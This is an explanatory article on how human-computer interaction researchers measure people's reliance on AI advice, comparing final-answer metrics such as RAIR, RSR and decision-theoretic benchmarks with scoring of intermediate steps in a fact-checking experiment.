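# Measuring reliance on AI step by step: intermediate decisions and final answers in human-AI studies

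## How reliance on AI advice is measured

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people act on an AI system's recommendations. Researchers in human-computer interaction study it because AI systems now advise people on tasks such as reading breast scans and granting loans, and the advice is sometimes wrong. The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

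Most studies look for these patterns in a person's final answer to a task. But many tasks consist of several smaller judgements, and a person can go wrong at any of them. Some researchers have therefore begun to score these intermediate decisions too. Whether this improves on scoring only the final answer depends a good deal on what final-answer scores can already detect.

### Trust and reliance

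Researchers in this field distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of trust from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, who called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The 2023 paper gives the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but may still conclude that following the advice is the best option, while another client may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

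People's trust in an AI and their reliance on its advice can differ within a single experiment. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had led to it. Average trust, measured by a questionnaire with a seven-point scale, was practically the same, at 4.45 in the first group and 4.40 in the second. But when people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, the first group switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases and the second in 38.9%.

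Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Either motive can lead people to rely on a system they don't think highly of, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what they did.

### The two-stage procedure and its four ratios

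If someone's final answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the AI influenced it without knowing what that person would have answered alone. The two-stage procedure provides this baseline by having people answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. It comes from older psychological research on the judge-advisor system, which examined how a decision-maker (the "judge") uses advice from other people. The procedure is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

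He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used it with logical reasoning problems. Participants read a short paragraph and chose one of four options. The same problem then came back with the AI's choice beside their own, and they could change their answer. From the two answers and the advice, the researchers computed four ratios:

- **Agreement fraction** = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all final answers
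- **Switch fraction** = moves to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements with the AI
- **RAIR** (relative AI reliance) = moves to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
- **RSR** (relative self-reliance) = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The agreement and switch fractions are older than RAIR and RSR. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used both fractions in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Researchers can compute them without knowing the correct answers, which RAIR and RSR require. Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR as a pair, in which a low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same RAIR and RSR formulas in a study where lay people chose between diagnoses of common cold, influenza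 and dengue.

### Ten tasks, worked through

Suppose a person works through ten yes-or-no tasks with an AI that is right on seven of them. Because each task has only two possible answers, the person and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

| AI's advice | A's first answer | A's final answer | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 3 |
| right | wrong | right (switched) | 3 |
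| right | wrong | wrong (kept) | 1 |
| wrong | right | right (kept) | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong (switched) | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

A's first answer was wrong on four of the tasks where the AI was right, and she switched to the AI's answer on three of them, so her RAIR is 3/4, or 0.75. Her first answer was right on two of the tasks where the AI was wrong, and she kept it on one, so her RSR is 1/2, or 0.5. Seven of her final answers are right, up from five on her own, so her final accuracy is 0.7. Eight of her final answers match the AI's, so her agreement fraction is 0.8. Her first answer differed from the AI's on six tasks, and she switched to the AI's answer on four of them, so her switch fraction is 4/6.

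In the same example, four other people, B to E, get the same ten tasks and advice as A and give the same first answers. They differ only in what they do on the six disagreements.

| Person | Right switches (of 4) | Right answers kept (of 2) | Accuracy | Agreement | Switch | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4/6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4/6 | 1 | 1 |
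| C | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4/6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6/6 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2/6 | 0.5 | 1 |

A, B and C have the same agreement fraction and the same switch fraction, but B handles every disagreement correctly, while C gives up both of the right answers that were worth keeping and gains nothing overall from the advice. These two older ratios measure how often people follow the AI, but they don't measure whether people were right to follow it.

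Final accuracy has a different limitation, since people can get the same score while using advice differently. A, D and E all score 0.7, but D copies the AI every time, and E is so reluctant to change answers that two pieces of good advice go unused. A designer would want to help D and E in opposite ways, but couldn't tell that from their accuracy.

This also happened with real participants in *Knowing About Knowing*. Some of them underestimated their own score on a first batch of six problems, then did a second batch after a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Their agreement fraction (0.68 to 0.70) and switch fraction (0.47 to 0.48) barely changed, but their accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, their RAIR from 0.68 to 0.45 and their RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. Part of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers selected this group by its first-batch results. Whatever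 the cause, these participants handled advice much worse on the second batch, and this could not be seen from agreement and switching alone.

RAIR and RSR distinguish all five people in the table only when used together. B and D both have a perfect RAIR, but D got it by accepting all advice. In yes-or-no tasks, adding the two measures gives a simple check for this. If someone switches on a fixed share of disagreements regardless of who is right, their RAIR will on average equal that share and their RSR will equal one minus it, so the sum will be 1. Only a sum above 1 indicates that a person switched to right advice more readily than to wrong advice.

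In the hotel review study, people who saw no highlights gave up a wrong answer for right advice in 29.6% of cases (the RAIR) and a right answer for wrong advice in 28.1% (an RSR of 71.9%). Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But because the two switching rates are almost equal, these people seem to have mostly stuck with their first answer, whether or not the advice was right. With highlights, the rates were 38.9% for right advice and 30.6% for wrong advice. This gap of about eight points is some evidence that the highlights helped people tell right advice from wrong, though the rise in RAIR only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

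The two ratios also have limitations. A's RSR of 0.5 rests on two tasks, so one different final answer would have made it 0 or 1. The ratio is undefined for someone with no tasks that count toward it. When a task has more than two options, as in the logic problems, a person can also drop a right answer after wrong advice and pick a third option that neither they nor the AI had proposed. RSR correctly counts this as a failure of self-reliance, but the person has hardly relied on the AI.

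### Why agreement is not yet reliance

A's answers matched the AI's on eight tasks. On four of these, she had already chosen the same answer before she saw any advice, and both were right on three and wrong on one. On the other four, she switched to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction counts all eight matches equally.

Zhang and colleagues called switching the stricter measure for this reason. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and whenever a participant's own prediction matched the model's, the software entered it as final without asking again. Those trials raised the agreement figure even though participants hadn't decided whether to follow the AI. The extra matches can also hide a real effect. In one comparison, participants saw the model's prediction alone, with its confidence score, or with an explanation. The type of display had a statistically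 significant effect on how often they switched (p = .028) but no detectable effect on how often they agreed (p = .54). Each group had only nine people, so the result should be treated with caution, but it shows that two measures of reliance can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour.

Researchers differ on how to count tasks where the person and the AI agree from the start. On one such task, A and the AI made the same mistake. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance because A's final answer follows wrong advice, so she over-relied on two of the three tasks where the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave the task out, so by their count she over-relied on one of two. They argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can establish objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.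 They also see an ethical difference between a physician who would have found a cancer but drops the diagnosis after wrong advice and one who would have missed it anyway.

That argument seems right about blame, since it is odd to count an error among the harms of AI advice if the advice did not change the answer. But a person who is unsure of an answer may stop thinking about it once the AI agrees. That is surely a form of reliance, and these ratios miss it because they leave out agreements. Leaving them out also shrinks the data. *Why not both?* (2023) kept only the trials on which participants had first disagreed with the model, and lost so much statistical power that its tests found no significant differences.

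### Intermediate decisions and the three levels of scoring

The measures described so far treat a task as one decision with one piece of advice. This works for judging whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, but less well for the output of a large language model, which often contains several claims or arguments. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may accept some parts and reject others. For example, a user might accept the model's argument but not follow its recommendation, and a measure that records only "accepted" or "rejected" cannot adequately describe that user's reliance. One of the remedies Ibrahim and colleagues propose is to record acceptance separately for each component.

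Fact-checking offers a tidier case, because a complicated claim often splits into parts that are each true or false. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, who ran an experiment on such claims, give the example of a trade treaty. The claim is that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty created to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are parties to it. A language model split this into three sub-facts:

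1. The GATS is a treaty.
2. Its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to the service sector.
3. All WTO members are parties to it.

The claim is true only if all three sub-facts are true. A person's judgement on any one of them is an intermediate decision, meaning a judgement on one part of a task, made while working towards the final answer.

The final answer alone shows little about these judgements. All three sub-facts are true, and someone who answers "true" may have verified each of them, or may have checked the first and accepted the other two without checking. When a claim is false, a person can even reach the right answer through wrong judgements. If the third sub-fact had been false, someone who wrongly doubted the first and believed the other two would still have rejected the claim and received full marks.

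Participants had three Wikipedia excerpts for each sub-fact, such as whether all WTO members are parties to the treaty. Not every excerpt contained what they needed, so they also had to judge which ones did. A researcher can therefore score the same work at three levels: the final answer, the sub-facts, and the relevance of the excerpts.

The four ratios above measure reliance on the **final answer**, the person's conclusion about the whole claim. Reliance can also be measured at each **step**, by whether the person judged each sub-fact correctly. For this, He and colleagues propose AR-Intermediate, a person's average accuracy on the intermediate decisions. Someone who gets two of the three treaty sub-facts right scores 2/3 on that claim, and the measure averages these scores over all claims.

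At the evidence level, AR-Evidence measures how well participants recognised which documents were useful. In one version of the experiment, they labelled each excerpt as useless or as partly supporting, fully supporting or contradicting the sub-fact. AR-Evidence is the share of these labels that match an expert's.

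## The case for judging reliance by the final decision

Judging reliance by the final decision takes much less work than scoring sub-facts and excerpts, and the final decision is the one with consequences. If a newspaper prints a false claim about a trade treaty, its readers form the same false belief whichever sub-fact the fact-checker got wrong.

Final decisions are also easier to compare across tasks and take less work to score. Judging a hotel review and reading a knee scan have no steps in common, but both end in an answer that is right or wrong. Scoring the final decision takes only one label per task, such as "true" for the treaty claim. Scoring that claim at all three levels takes thirteen labels: one for the verdict, three for the sub-facts and nine for the excerpts.

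A final-answer score also lets people work in their own way. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues point out in *Under what influence* (2026) that expert diagnosis often depends on tacit knowledge and habits of visual inspection that are hard to quantify. A radiologist who sees at a glance that a ligament is torn may have no sub-decisions to report, and if asked for them, she would have to read the scan differently than usual.

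### Three views of the same decision

Comparison across tasks works only if researchers score final decisions in the same way, and so far they don't. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They sort these into three views:

- **Traditional** (10 studies): people should end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they thought at first.
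- **Appropriateness** (10 studies): what matters is how people handle disagreements with the AI, which RAIR and RSR measure.
- **Dominance** (2 studies): what matters is whether the AI's pull on people's decisions helps or harms them.

The same behaviour can have very different names under these views. If someone starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and switches to it, this is "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view and "correct AI reliance" on the appropriateness view, but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

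The metrics vary just as much. Sixteen of the 22 studies report final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on a common set and recommend standardising the metrics.

This weakens the claim that final decisions are easy to compare, but the problem is fairly minor, because anyone with the raw data from a two-stage study can compute nearly all these metrics. The field still lacks an agreed standard for how well a person could have done.

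### What a rational decision-maker would earn

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose such a standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers who break down the errors in such results often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

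Their solution is to compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the same information as the person and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, but doesn't know the correct answers. On every task, it picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff.

Suppose a two-stage study pays $0.50 for each right answer on 100 yes-or-no tasks, and the AI labels each of its answers "sure" or "unsure". On 40 tasks the person's first answer matches the AI's, and 34 of these are right. They differ on the other 60:

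| AI's label | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| unsure | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The calculation then has four steps.

1. **The baseline** is what the better of two blanket policies would earn. Always keeping one's own answer gives 58 right answers, or $29. Always following the AI gives 70, or $35, so the baseline is $35.
2. **The benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker would earn. It follows the AI when the AI is sure and keeps the person's answer otherwise, which gives 34 + 32 + 16 = 82 right answers, or $41. The $6 between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the two sets of answers can add.
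3. **The mis-reliant benchmark** is what the rational decision-maker would earn if it had to follow the AI on as many disagreements as the real person did. It can still choose which ones.
4. **The two losses** divide up the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual earnings. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus actual earnings, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong tasks. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here $6.

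Three people, F, G and H, give the same first answers and differ only in when they follow the AI. The table assumes that when they follow the AI, its advice is right as often as advice with that label usually is.

| Person | Follows "sure" (of 40) | Follows "unsure" (of 20) | Earns | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 40 | 0 | $41 | $41 | 0 | 0 |
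| F | 40 | 10 | $38 | $38 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G | 35 | 5 | $38 | $41 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H | 35 | 15 | $35 | $38 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

F and G earn the same but have different problems. F follows the AI on 50 disagreements when 40 would be best, so F should follow it less. G follows it on 40, but five of these are cases where the AI's confidence was low, and G rejects its advice in five cases where its confidence was high. Telling G to trust the AI more or to trust it less would not help, because G needs help recognizing when the advice is good. A researcher can tell F and G apart without recording any intermediate decisions.

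The benchmark also shows that judging advice by hindsight can penalize rational decisions. Even the rational decision-maker gets 18 tasks wrong. On eight of them, it gives up a right answer because the AI was confident but wrong, so its RSR is only 16/24, or 0.67. That score would usually be read as over-reliance on the AI, although nobody with the same information could expect to earn more.

### Why the payoff has to be explicit

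A benchmark of this kind requires a stated payoff. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates payoffs with an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. With these numbers, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Someone who takes an umbrella after hearing a forecast of a 40% chance of rain has therefore decided well, even if it doesn't rain.

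If the payoffs were reversed, leaving the umbrella at home would have been right. Participants who don't know the payoffs have to guess what to aim for, and they may guess differently. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline, two of whom also worked on the reliance framework, checked how often studies of AI-assisted decisions avoid this problem. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision.

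Most of the existing evidence from final decisions falls short of the standard set by the best defenders of this approach. Researchers can easily fix this by telling participants how their answers will be scored and how reliable the information is, which doesn't require breaking the task into steps.

### What the framework finds in real experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the 2024 framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was best, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the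 wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in it would have helped almost not at all.

Another reanalysis examined a hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019). The benchmark was barely higher than the baseline because the AI was so much better than the participants that their own answers added almost nothing. Such an experiment leaves little room for a team to outperform the AI, and final accuracy alone would not have shown this.

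When every task is a different text, the data provide little evidence of how often the AI is right in similar cases. The main analysis behind these estimates therefore lets the rational decision-maker learn from the same data it then uses to make its choices, which comes close to giving it the answers. Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound and report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar tasks together, supports the same conclusions. The exact size of the discrimination loss is still uncertain.

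The 2025 paper goes further and uses final decisions to look for information that people failed to use. It assumes that if people use a piece of information, their decisions should vary with it. For example, to find out whether people used the temperature when deciding about the umbrella, a researcher estimates how much a rational decision-maker could earn from seeing only people's decisions, and how much from seeing both the decisions and the temperature. If the second figure is much higher, the temperature contained useful information that people didn't use.

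The same method can show how much an AI's predictions could add to what people already know. When Guo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, an AI whose predictions added more improved people's decisions more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise separates the value advice would have if used ideally from the value people get from it. It adds that a model's score on a standard test reflects the value of its advice alone, whereas an assistant's value depends on what the advice and the person's knowledge are worth together.

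### How much people rely and how well

The 2024 framework depends on knowing what each person would have answered alone. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) don't require a first answer. They argue that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgement, and that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it.

Two reanalyses suggest that asking people for a first answer changes how they use advice. Schoeffer and colleagues found that, in an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal but gave less accurate final answers than people who saw the AI's answer straight away. Guo and colleagues found something similar in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) on predicting re-arrest, where answering first reduced reliance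 loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. Most of the studies in the previous section used a two-stage procedure, which interrupts people's normal way of working and so may have changed the reliance they measured.

Schoeffer and colleagues need only three numbers: the AI's accuracy, people's final accuracy, and their adherence, which is the share of recommendations they follow. In yes-or-no tasks, these three determine everything else, because rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. The share of all tasks on which people follow right advice is:

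(final accuracy + adherence + AI accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

In their main example, the AI is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, people follow half of its recommendations at random and get 50% of their answers right. Two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy to 60%.

With the first kind, adherence falls to 30%. The formula gives (60 + 30 + 70 − 100) ÷ 2 = 30%, so all the advice that people follow is right. They reject every wrong recommendation, but also many right ones. With the second kind, adherence rises to 90%, and the formula gives 60%. People follow every wrong recommendation, and they are mistaken whenever they overrule the AI.

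Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy by the same amount. People given the first kind learned to recognise bad advice but became too sceptical, while those given the second only became more compliant. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI.

The framework also shows when people cannot beat the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will do worse than the AI alone. People can sometimes beat the AI by luck, though, so a higher score on a handful of tasks is weak evidence of skill. If an AI is right on seven tasks out of ten and someone follows seven of its recommendations at random, that person has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

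Like the agreement fraction, adherence includes cases in which people would have given the AI's answer anyway. This matters less when researchers assign people to conditions at random, since the groups should differ in adherence only because of the condition or by chance. But for a single group, researchers can't tell from adherence alone how often people gave the AI's answer because of the AI.

### Whether the AI changed anything

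Campagner and colleagues measure this more directly, but their method requires people to answer once before seeing the AI's advice. Their Influence Index is the chance-corrected agreement between people's final answers and the AI's, minus the same figure for their first answers. A value of zero means that seeing the advice brought people no closer to the AI. They computed the index for four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 clinicians. They also estimated how many decisions with AI support it takes to prevent one error.

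| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Influence Index | Decisions per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 12 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 19 |

Agreement with the AI was almost the same for the X-rays and the knee scans, but the AI had the most influence on the X-ray readings and the least on the knee scans. The radiologists reading knee scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. However, the X-ray result is based on only seven people reading twelve images each. The figure of zero influence for the knee scans is also hard to reconcile with the subgroup values, which are all slightly positive, from 0.03 to 0.18.

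Campagner and colleagues also try to include the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, in which the person and the AI agree from the start. They look at changes in confidence: the person should become more confident if both are right and less confident if both are wrong. This is a sensible way to detect influence that doesn't change an answer, but the rule counts a radiologist who is right, sees the AI agree and stays just as confident as not having relied on it appropriately. The knee-scan study's low appropriate-reliance score of 0.28 may partly reflect experts who were already confident.

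### What the final answer leaves out

These methods can show that people follow advice on the wrong tasks, but they reveal much less about why. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge either the AI or themselves. A task with several parts has more possible causes. Two fact-checkers may both accept a false claim about the trade treaty, one after misreading an excerpt and the other without opening any. Their final answers are identical, but the first needs clearer evidence and the second needs a reason to look at it.

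In the knee-scan study, too, the radiologists' first and final diagnoses don't show whether they underrated the AI or looked at its advice carefully and misread the scan. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists more aware of what the AI can do, which would help in the first case but probably do little in the second.

Looking for unused information narrows the possibilities, but only for information that the researcher has recorded over many decisions. Even then, it can't establish what people used. If an excerpt about WTO membership would add nothing to a group's verdicts, people in the group may have read it carefully or already known the answer.

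## The case for scoring every intermediate decision

The idea that people should judge an automated system part by part predates large language models. Lee and See call it functional specificity in *Trust in automation* (2004). It is high when a person's trust reflects what each function of a system can do, and low when trust reflects only how well the system works as a whole.

Suppose a research assistant program finds the right document 95% of the time, quotes it correctly 95% of the time and interprets it correctly 50% of the time. The average is 80%, but someone who expects each task to be done correctly 80% of the time will misjudge all three. They will check too many of its quotations and too few of its interpretations.

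Measuring trust in the whole system doesn't fill this gap. Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust in the research they reviewed. For instance, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and goodwill, while their trust in the organisation depended on support and fairness. Lee and See suggest that people may need separate information about each level of a system before they can trust its parts appropriately.

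People also have to know what the parts are. Lopez et al. (2022) point out in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that users learn how a system divides into components partly from its interface and partly from using it. But knowing the parts may not be enough. In *Team at your service*, an experiment on partly automated driving, each system in the car had its own conversational agent. The researchers expected this to help drivers match their trust to each system's abilities, but could not confirm that it did. The drivers distinguished the systems well but based their trust mainly on the one that drove the car.

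In their work on trust, Lee and See treated reliance as a choice between switching the automation on and leaving it off. They acknowledged that this was a simplification and that reliance is often a matter of degree. Supporters of step scoring want to avoid this simplification by recording what people do with each part of an AI's work.

### Different mistakes behind the same answer

The main argument for scoring every intermediate decision is practical, since a designer can fix a failure only after finding it. Schoeffer and colleagues separate reliance from decision quality, and step scoring goes further by splitting the decision into steps and scoring each one.

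One claim in the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues was about a group of emigrants called the Travelling Church. The claim had three sub-facts: the emigrants took no slaves with them, they crossed the frozen and dangerous Cumberland Gap, and the gap is a pass through the Cumberland Mountains. The claim was false, but the AI misjudged one sub-fact and told participants the claim was true. A participant who also answered "true" could have gone wrong at several points.

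| What the person did | What the step records would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread an excerpt | Wrong label for the excerpt, wrong answer on the sub-fact | Clearer excerpts |
| Understood the excerpt but drew the wrong conclusion | Right label, wrong answer on the sub-fact | Practice in weighing evidence |
| Judged every sub-fact correctly, then gave in to the AI | Right answers on all sub-facts, wrong final answer | A reminder of the person's own answers |

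A two-stage procedure can reveal that someone gave in to the AI, but it can't show whether they misread an excerpt or drew the wrong conclusion, because their first answer is wrong in both cases.

Final answers can also misrepresent a person's weaknesses. Suppose someone judges both true and false sub-facts correctly 80% of the time, and accepts a claim only after accepting all three of its sub-facts. If their mistakes are independent, they will correctly accept 51% of true claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But they will correctly reject 87% of claims with one false sub-fact, because they accept such a claim only if they wrongly accept the false sub-fact and rightly accept both true ones, which happens 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8).

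The person is equally good at recognising true and false sub-facts. The gap between 51% and 87% comes entirely from the rule that one false part makes the whole claim false. A researcher who had only the final answers would probably conclude that the person is far too sceptical, and might encourage them to be more trusting. In 36% of the false claims, the person also gives the right final answer after misjudging at least one sub-fact.

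### Ten claims and four ways of working

He and colleagues designed their experiment to record these judgements. Their AI used a method called ProgramFC, in which GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, split each claim into sub-facts. A smaller open model, flan-t5-xl, judged each sub-fact using Wikipedia excerpts, and the program combined those answers into a verdict.

The researchers collected their data in January 2024, and both models are now far out of date. The models' age matters less than it might seem, because the researchers set the AI's accuracy by choosing which claims to include. A newer model would make fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on the same claims, but the experiment tests how people handle advice that is wrong 30% of the time.

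The claims came from a public fact-checking dataset. The researchers found 1,127 claims that split into three sub-facts, and the AI was right on 67.7% of these. They drew 40 candidates and kept the 15 whose split was correct. From these they chose ten, five true and five false, with the AI right on seven. On each of the three claims it got wrong, the AI had also misjudged one or two sub-facts. On two of the other claims, the excerpts lacked the information to settle one of the sub-facts.

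That selection made the step scores cleaner than they would be in everyday use. If an AI omits part of a claim when splitting it into sub-facts, a person can judge every listed sub-fact correctly and still get the claim wrong. Scoring steps relies on the steps being the right ones, and the researchers had to discard more than half of their candidates to ensure this.

The 233 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They received £4, plus a 5p bonus for each correct decision. The experiment used the two-stage procedure. Participants could first answer "uncertain", but their final answer had to be "true" or "false". Each person worked in one of four conditions, with 54 to 62 people in each.

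| Condition | Before the AI's verdict | Together with the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Judges the whole claim, with all nine excerpts on one page | Nothing more |
| MST-GT | Judges the whole claim, with all nine excerpts on one page | Sees the AI's sub-facts and its answer to each |
| MSTworkflow | Judges the three sub-facts in turn, with three excerpts for each | Sees the AI's sub-facts and its answer to each |
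| MSTworkflow+ | Judges the three sub-facts in turn and labels how useful each excerpt is | Sees the AI's sub-facts and its answer to each |

MST stands for "multi-step transparent" and GT for "global transparency". Global transparency means showing how the AI split the task and what it answered at each step. Local transparency means showing the evidence the AI used at one step. The two workflow conditions provide local transparency by placing each sub-fact next to its own three excerpts.

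Before collecting any data, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

- **H1:** Showing people the AI's steps makes them rely on it more.
- **H2:** People who work through the steps rely on the AI more appropriately than people who judge the claim in one go.
- **H3:** Among people who work through the steps, those who make more accurate intermediate decisions rely more appropriately on the AI's final advice.

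Researchers could test H1 and H2 with final answers alone. H3 requires a score for the steps.

### How the step scores work

AR-Intermediate, a person's average accuracy on sub-facts, has this formula:

AR-Intermediate = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/M) × Σⱼ 1[Dᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ]

Here N is the number of claims and M the number of sub-facts in each. Dᵢⱼ is the person's judgement on sub-fact j of claim i, and Gᵢⱼ is the expert's. The last term equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

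AR-Evidence works in the same way, one level further down:

AR-Evidence = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/M) × Σⱼ (1/|Sᵢⱼ|) × Σₛ 1[Uₛ = Eₛ]

Sᵢⱼ is the set of excerpts for one sub-fact, and |Sᵢⱼ| is the number of excerpts in it. Uₛ is the person's label for excerpt s, and Eₛ is the expert's label.

The study used ten claims, with three sub-facts per claim and three excerpts per sub-fact. AR-Intermediate is therefore the number of correct sub-fact judgements divided by 30, and AR-Evidence is the number of matching excerpt labels divided by 90. Participants in the two workflow conditions had an average AR-Intermediate of 0.73, or about 22 of 30 sub-facts. Only participants in MSTworkflow+ labelled excerpts, and their average AR-Evidence was 0.64, or about 58 of 90 labels.

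An average of 0.73 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who answered "true" every time without reading anything could have scored as high as 0.83. All 15 sub-facts of the five true claims were true. Each of the five false claims needed only one false sub-fact, so up to ten of their 15 sub-facts could also be true, for a total of 25 out of 30.

This doesn't mean that participants were answering blindly, since people who answer "true" every time make different mistakes from people who read carefully. But AR-Intermediate combines wrongly accepted and wrongly doubted sub-facts in one number, much as final accuracy combines over-reliance and under-reliance. Separate scores for true and false sub-facts would distinguish the two kinds of mistake. *User Interaction Dataset for paper "Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance"* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) makes the participants' decisions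 public, so other researchers should be able to calculate these scores.

The step records also include participants' confidence in each sub-fact, rated on a five-point scale. Their confidence in the least certain of the three sub-facts was about half a point below their average for all three. A single rating for the whole claim could not show which part a person doubted, where help would probably be most useful.

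### Results in the four conditions

The final answers gave the workflow little support. He and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Control | MST-GT | MSTworkflow | MSTworkflow+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so only the Control group did slightly better than it would have by copying the AI. Control also had the highest RAIR and RSR, although the differences in RAIR were not statistically significant. The results therefore did not support H2.

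He and colleagues count H1 as supported because agreement was higher in MST-GT than in Control. But the difference was only 0.03, and their results table doesn't list it among the significant pairwise comparisons. The agreement results are therefore weak evidence that people relied more on the AI after seeing its steps.

RSR shows a clearer difference, at 0.73 in Control and 0.47 in MST-GT. People who saw the AI's steps were therefore more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. People in MSTworkflow saw the same steps but had already judged the sub-facts themselves, and their RSR was 0.65. He and colleagues infer that working through the sub-facts reduces the over-reliance that comes from seeing the AI's steps. This is plausible, but the AI was wrong on only three claims, so each person's RSR is based on at most three answers.

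The sum of RAIR and RSR was 1.33 in Control, 1.13 in MSTworkflow, 1.01 in MST-GT and 0.98 in MSTworkflow+. The sum would be about 1 if participants switched indiscriminately. This comparison is only rough here because participants could first answer "uncertain", but it suggests that people in MST-GT and MSTworkflow+ barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

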